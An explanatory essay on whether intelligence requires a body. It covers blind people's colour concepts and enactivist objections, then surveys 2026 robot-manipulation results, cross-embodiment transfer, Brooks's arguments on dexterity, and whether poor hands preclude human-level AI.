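Reading about actions activates brain areas that control movement, and words for colours activate visual areas. Supporters of embodied cognition take this as evidence that people understand words by partly re-creating the experiences they describe. But critics object that the activity might play no part in understanding, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out. People blind from birth offer a better test because they have no experience of colour to re-create.

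The philosopher John Locke thought that people born blind could not truly understand colour. Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of manufactured objects. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind and sighted people both understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also made similar inferences about completely new objects based on each object's category. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, thinks this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green.

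Blind people's knowledge has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to group them. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also reports differences in fine detail, especially for animals.

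Language therefore seems to convey general structure and causes well, but to leave out some details that people see and rarely mention. This fits Chalmers's view that a thinker without sight could know a great deal about colour without fully grasping it. The evidence from blind people doesn't show that language alone can produce a mind, because they can still hear, touch and move.

### Why not give the machine a body?

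Even if intelligence requires a body, human-level AI is still possible. Engineers could train an AI in a robot or a simulated body if intelligence needs a body to develop, and leave it connected to that body if intelligence also needs one to be exercised. Tan and Jaiswal's own definition of embodiment includes virtual environments.

Wolfendale distinguishes three things a human body does. It contains the physical machinery of thought, connects that machinery to the world, and gives the thinker the practical skills to deal with its surroundings. These need not all happen in one place. A computer in a data centre could do the thinking for a distant robot, which would supply the senses and skills.

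An enactivist who requires a *living* body would not accept this. A robot relies on people to charge and repair it rather than rebuilding itself, and a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. Programming the robot to look for a charger wouldn't meet the requirement, because its designers would have chosen that goal.

Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a difficult long-term goal, and that a sufficiently demanding digital task could take its place. This is a good reply to the view that the difficulty of staying alive makes organisms intelligent. It doesn't address the enactivist claim that goals matter to an organism because it would stop existing if it failed to meet them.

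But requiring a living body doesn't rule out AI either. Engineers might one day build artificial life, such as a machine that makes its own parts from materials around it and falls apart if it stops doing so. Nobody knows how to build an intelligent machine of this kind, but that doesn't make it impossible in principle. The enactivist also has to say what a non-living machine couldn't do. If the answer is nothing, the objection doesn't affect human-level AI by the performance standard.

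### What the achievements of 2026 show

Recent AI results test several of these claims. In 2026, systems that worked with symbols and had no body or physical surroundings to explore solved major open problems in mathematics. Such systems also do a growing share of AI research.

This refutes the physical grounding hypothesis as a claim about all intelligent systems, at least if intelligence includes research in mathematics. Brooks's view that reasoning is the easy part doesn't answer this objection, because he thought it was easy only once a creature could perceive and move. These systems became excellent at reasoning without going through that stage.

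The same achievements refute the strongest form of the development claim, that every system has to grow up in its own body to become capable of advanced thought. They also refute the exercise claim for mathematics, programming and much other work that people do at a computer. And they count heavily against Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 prediction, quoted by Chalmers, that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test of intelligence. Many current systems have also learned from images, so they aren't a perfect test of that prediction, but learning from images is still very different from having a body.

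Jaeger and colleagues' argument that only organisms can judge relevance is harder to test with proofs. A famous mathematical problem comes with exact definitions and a clear standard of success, so people have already decided some of what is relevant. AI research is a better test, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and what to make of an unexpected result. The growing role of AI systems in that work is evidence against the argument. It isn't decisive, because people still do part of the research and may be supplying some of the judgement.

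The constitution claim could still be true if it concerns meaning or experience, since no proof can show whether the system that produced it understood anything in Harnad's sense. The exercise claim could also still be true for physical work. A system can solve a famous problem and still be unable to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, though making tea also depends on how good robots are.

Defenders of embodiment can also point out that these systems learned from text and images made by people with bodies. Words such as "heavy", "behind" and "grasp" reflect what people have lifted, looked for and held. This leaves open a weaker development claim, that intelligence has to begin in creatures with bodies even if machines can later inherit it from them. Some evidence from narrow domains counts against this claim. In 2017 a program learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself,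 without studying human games. But people gave it the rules, and nobody has yet built a system with broad abilities that learned nothing from human data.

The weaker claim may therefore be true, but it isn't an obstacle to human-level AI, because people with bodies have already produced the data. Mathematicians also rely on what earlier people learned by counting objects and measuring land, and can prove new theorems without repeating that work.

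## How far are robots from human physical ability, and what does the gap show?

No robot can yet reliably make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the best robots now succeed at some ordinary chores more than half the time, and some of the best results come from general AI models that could already write and reason before anyone used them to control a robot arm.

### Unfamiliar homes and objects

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, rented 30 homes that its robots had never entered and had them tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Tencent Technology, in *Figure Rented 30 Homes*, says that to pass a tidying trial a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a person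 meant failure. The robots had learned all three chores elsewhere, so the trials tested whether they could cope with new homes, toys and bedding, not whether they could work out a new chore.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how well the robots do at each step. If a robot has 14 toys to put away and its attempts are independent, a 56 per cent chance of finishing means a 96 per cent chance of putting each one away. To finish 99 per cent of its trials, it would have to fail with no more than about one toy in 1,400. A robot that is far from dependable can therefore look nearly perfect in a short video.

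Robots' speed also varies by task. *Figure's New Model Is Here* (Zhidongxi, 2026) describes footage of a robot tidying a living room in about a minute and a half but taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Most robots of this kind use a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (November 2026), Yoon, Müller and Koltun of Apple instead let a general AI model command robot arms directly and adjust its actions as the task went on. The model succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across twelve tasks, without demonstrations or training for any of them. It failed a twentieth as often as a strong VLA, which implies that the VLA failed about three-quarters of the time.

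Longer tasks are harder for robots. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a robot in unfamiliar simulated kitchens. It completed 92 per cent of the simplest tasks, but only 58 per cent of those that combine several steps in ways the benchmark's training data doesn't cover.

VLAs typically struggle with counting, precise fits and rearranged scenes. In real-robot trials from *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), the robot put bread on a plate in 12 of 15 attempts, but it never shook a pepper pot the requested number of times or put the requested number of blocks in a box. Over all ten tasks, it succeeded in 44 of 150 trials. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that a VLA called π<sub>0.5</sub> took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a ring onto a square peg or hung a cup on a holder, although it had trained on all three tasks. It succeeded 24 per cent of the time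 on tasks it had not trained on. In the Auriga tests, random layouts lowered the success rates of some trained models by as much as a third.

### What robots are paid to do

Most paid work for autonomous robots involves moving around or picking things up in places designed for it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed 14 tasks in February 2026. Robots were already delivering food, hauling ore and inspecting underwater pipes commercially. Warehouse robots that unload boxes were over 99 per cent reliable, and one company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for commercial laundry customers. But no robot could cook a range of simple meals, assemble IKEA furniture or clean a whole kitchen. Robots also typically took three to ten times as long as a person.

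The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, so the figure is weak evidence of how well humanoids use their hands. Factory work is better evidence. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure's humanoids contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars and that 40 newer robots now work at the same plant.

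Household robots have not yet become a comparable business. Physical Intelligence, a leading maker of robot models, had no revenue in October 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. That month the company began letting other firms use its models, but its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload their own data and retrain the model for each application. Customers wouldn't need to do that if the models worked reliably in any setting.

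Nobody has good figures for how much work remote human operators do. According to Rivière and Denain, one firm that runs cleaning robots in offices said only that many unusual cases needed an operator. Promotional videos are little help. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers. In three, all from Figure, the company stated that the robot was acting by itself. In five, the maker didn't say whether it was.

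### From an instruction to a movement

Physical Intelligence's π<sub>0.7</sub> (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how a VLA works. Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer.

1. A language model breaks the job into short instructions, starting with "pick up the sweet potato".
2. An image generator takes the current camera view and draws how the scene should look a few seconds later, perhaps with the gripper closed around the potato.
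3. The main network receives this picture, the short instruction, up to four camera views and the angles of the robot's joints. It also receives a few frames from the previous seconds, so that it can tell what has just happened.
4. A smaller network starts with 50 random motor commands and refines them in five passes. They end up resembling the movements that followed similar scenes and instructions in the training data.
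5. A simple controller drives each joint towards the angle it has been given. After 15 or 25 commands, which take up to half a second, the robot switches to a newly calculated set.

A five-minute task takes about 15,000 commands, in at least 600 such rounds. Because the robot recalculates its commands often, it can recover from mistakes. If the potato rolls away, the next images show its new position and the next commands send the gripper there.

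The training data includes failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Labels record each attempt's speed, quality and any mistakes, so the network learns what both good and bad work look like. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify the highest quality and no mistakes.

Simply asking π<sub>0.7</sub> to cook the potato didn't work, because nobody had collected robot data for that task and it had too many stages. But a person could coach the robot through it one step at a time. Ai and colleagues then trained the part that writes the robot's short instructions on what the coach had said, and the robot did about as well without the coach. They recorded no new movements, so what the robot had lacked was knowledge of what to do next.

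### One model, many bodies

Robots have different joints, cameras and grippers, so a command that closes one robot's gripper might swing another's elbow. In 2023 researchers from many laboratories pooled their recordings in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, hoping that a model trained on many different robots would learn what they have in common.

The collection helped less with new bodies than researchers might have hoped. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) point out that it covers only a few dozen types of robot, and that VLAs trained on many bodies still rarely worked on a new one. Even a different gripper or a camera moved to another part of the wrist could make them fail. Zha and colleagues therefore trained a model to describe movements in ordinary language, such as "move left 5 cm", which means the same thing for every arm, alongside the motor commands. The model succeeded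 in more than half of its trials on robots it had never encountered, about twice as often as the best earlier VLAs.

*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) takes the idea further with a model that works only with the positions of objects relative to the gripper and receives no information about the robot's joints. Each robot's own software moves the gripper into place. *OmniAct* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a model on a million computer-generated robots, far more than anyone could build. On simulated bodies that were new to it, the model did better than every system it was compared with, including GPT-6 Astra.

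Robots can also learn skills from video of other bodies. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict both what a camera will see next and how to move. Adding video of a different robot, without motor commands, raised its average progress on nine new tasks from 38 to 55 per cent. Adding video of people instead raised it to 54 per cent.

The most demanding transfer so far involved folding shirts. Physical Intelligence collected its folding data mainly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of much longer and heavier industrial arms. On the industrial arms, π<sub>0.7</sub> folded shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. People operating the small arms had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the industrial arms the model gripped from directly above, which suited their reach better.

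| Model | New body | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLAs | Five simulated arms | near 0% |
| Earlier methods designed for transfer | The same five arms | up to 33% |
| *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* | The same five arms | 80% |
| Zha and colleagues | Several real robots | over 50% |
| π<sub>0.7</sub>, folding shirts | Real arms it had used only for other tasks | 80% |

The task in the last row is easier in one respect, because π<sub>0.7</sub> had already been trained on data from the industrial arms. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that "zero-shot", the usual term for success without extra training, can refer to a new room, a new body or a new pairing of the two. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others.

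### Is this like moving a mind?

Moving a learned controller into a different body is the closest engineering equivalent to the operation in the change-of-body argument. The controller still works, sometimes by finding a method that suits the new body better.

But a robot controller is much easier to move between bodies than a person would be. Nearly all these bodies are arms with simple grippers. The controller's visual memory covers a few seconds, and it doesn't depend on hormones or signals from a heart and gut. It also loses some ability in the move. Ai and colleagues report that π<sub>0.7</sub> often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at familiar tasks, but only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the task, or its pairing with a particular robot, is new. A person who lost that much skill in a new body would consider it a serious disability, at least until they had practised.

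The shirt experiment contains a better test of the argument. To find out how hard the task was, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts with the industrial arms by remote control. They had spent an average of 375 hours operating robots but had never folded a shirt with this robot. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time on their first attempts. So human minds could use unfamiliar arms with two-fingered grippers for delicate work almost immediately. But the operators, like the patients with brain implants, could still draw on their own bodies in their thinking.

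General AI models started without bodies and can now control robots. *Show-Harness* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro operates two makes of robot arm. To switch between them, the researchers change only the program that translates the model's instructions into motor commands. These models learned language and reasoning before movement, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended in 1990.

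### Why are hands so hard?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. He attributed this contrast, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both well without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and seems hard because people are bad at it.

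The paradox still describes AI quite well, since systems that prove famous conjectures have trouble hanging up a cup. But the evolutionary explanation fits the details less well. Animals could navigate long before any had hands, so if older abilities are harder to engineer, navigation should be harder for robots than handling objects, yet it is much easier. Rivière and Denain give a simpler explanation, that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

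A lack of data also explains part of the gap. People have written a great deal about what they think but almost nothing about how they move their fingers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one of the largest efforts to collect movement data, with more than 100,000 hours of recordings. A 17-year-old has been awake for about that long and can load a dishwasher in a stranger's house, so either people learn much more from each hour or their experience contains information that the recordings lack.

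A lack of touch may help explain the gap between robots and people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks describes a film of a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. π<sub>0.7</sub> receives camera images and the angles of the robot's joints, but no touch data.

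Robot hands have improved slowly. Since the 1960s the standard design has been a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, and all the robots in the π<sub>0.7</sub> experiments use it. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Battery life and safety also limit humanoids. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours. Brooks says humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, so a falling robot can hit someone hard. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, and its limbs carry about eight times as much energy at the same speed. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

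### Will more data produce dexterity?

Brooks thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. For speech, they split the sound into frequency bands.
2. They could do this because people had already spent decades, or in the case of writing millennia, learning to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words.
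3. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So a robot that learns from video of people's hands will not become dexterous, however much video it sees.

He adds that most robots learn which action to take in response to what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

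Those who expect more data to solve the problem point to language models. One reader of Brooks's essay argued that these models mastered language from text alone, though sceptics had said this was impossible because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. The reader suggested that enough video might likewise make up for a missing sense of touch. Tencent Technology reports that Figure is pursuing this approach, and that Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour, grows by about 100,000 hours every two days.

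Figure's results from the 30 homes support the optimists. Figure trained two versions of the same model on the same examples of the three chores, but only one had first learned from Index. That version completed 56 per cent of the trials, and the other completed 9 per cent. Experience recorded from human bodies evidently helps a robot a great deal.

The chores don't test Brooks's main claim very well, however. His essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that robots can fold towels without touch because the task needs precision of only one to three centimetres and a camera can show whether the grip is good. Holson's list of challenges for humanoids, which any eight-year-old could manage, includes harder jobs such as using a key. When Physical Intelligence attempted tasks from that list, its robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time, according to Rivière and Denain, and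 the key worked only in locks that the robot had probably trained on.

His forecast looks more doubtful. By February 2026 the battery maker CATL was using humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and it reported 99 per cent reliability at human speed. This takes dexterity, though it is a single task in a fixed setting. It is less clear whether the robots save money, but it would be surprising if nobody found a profitable use for them before 2035. Part of the complaint about planning also does not apply to π<sub>0.7</sub>, which chooses a short-term goal and then moves towards it.

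The Apple results suggest that both sides put too much weight on recorded movement. Yoon and colleagues used no demonstrations and still did far better than models trained on demonstrations. The pattern is similar in simulated kitchens, where Xiaomi's model, with its 100,000 hours of data, completed 57 per cent of tasks on the RoboCasa365 benchmark. *Auriga Technical Report* gives GPT-6 Astra 73 per cent on the benchmark's 50 test tasks without any robot-specific training. General knowledge seems to make up for a lot of missing practice, at least where the movements are simple. A robot will still need some kind of sensor in its fingers to reach into a bag and find the keys by feel, which is one of Brooks's examples.

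### Does the gap reveal a limit?

None of the causes above is a barrier in principle. Engineers can record more movement and build better touch sensors, grippers and batteries. The human hand, which weighs about half a kilogram, shows that a light, capable hand is physically possible.

The speed of improvement supports the same conclusion. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 22.5 per cent of trials with the standard control software and 57.7 per cent with Auriga's, so the way it was connected to the robot caused nearly half of its original failures. It did better still when researchers let objects move without an arm, because it could often identify where they should go but couldn't get the arm to put them there.

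None of this guarantees that progress will continue until robots match people. Going from 56 to 99 per cent in a stranger's home could take much longer than going from 9 to 56, because the remaining failures will have many rare causes. That would delay useful robots, but it would not show that they are impossible.

### Can a machine without good hands be human-level?

Human-level AI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, but manual work is partly cognitive. A plumber has to work out where a leak is coming from, decide what to take apart first and notice when something unexpected happens. The plumber also needs fingers that can feel whether a thread has caught.

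One way to separate a robot's physical limits from the AI's intellectual ones is to have the AI and a skilled person control the same robot. On the shirt-folding task, both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. The person's failures don't show a lack of human-level intelligence, so the AI's similar failure rate doesn't either. A simpler test is to have the AI instruct a person who has ordinary hands but doesn't know the job. If the person can fix a leak by following those instructions, the AI has done the thinking a plumber would normally do.

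Brooks argues that humanoids won't replace factory workers soon. When a reader mentioned a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch, he replied that she could not do many factory jobs at normal speed, and that people without arms live full lives but can't do those jobs either unless someone redesigns the work. His reply is fair as a point about factory work, but nobody would conclude from it that the law clerk has less than human-level intelligence.

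So a machine can still count as human-level AI if the lack of good hands is all that keeps it from doing manual work, but not if it has good hands and can't work out what to do with them. The VLA that never shook the pepper the right number of times failed in the second way, since it could evidently hold and move things. Anyone forecasting how many jobs AI will replace needs a stricter standard, because a machine can't replace a plumber unless it can also do the physical work.
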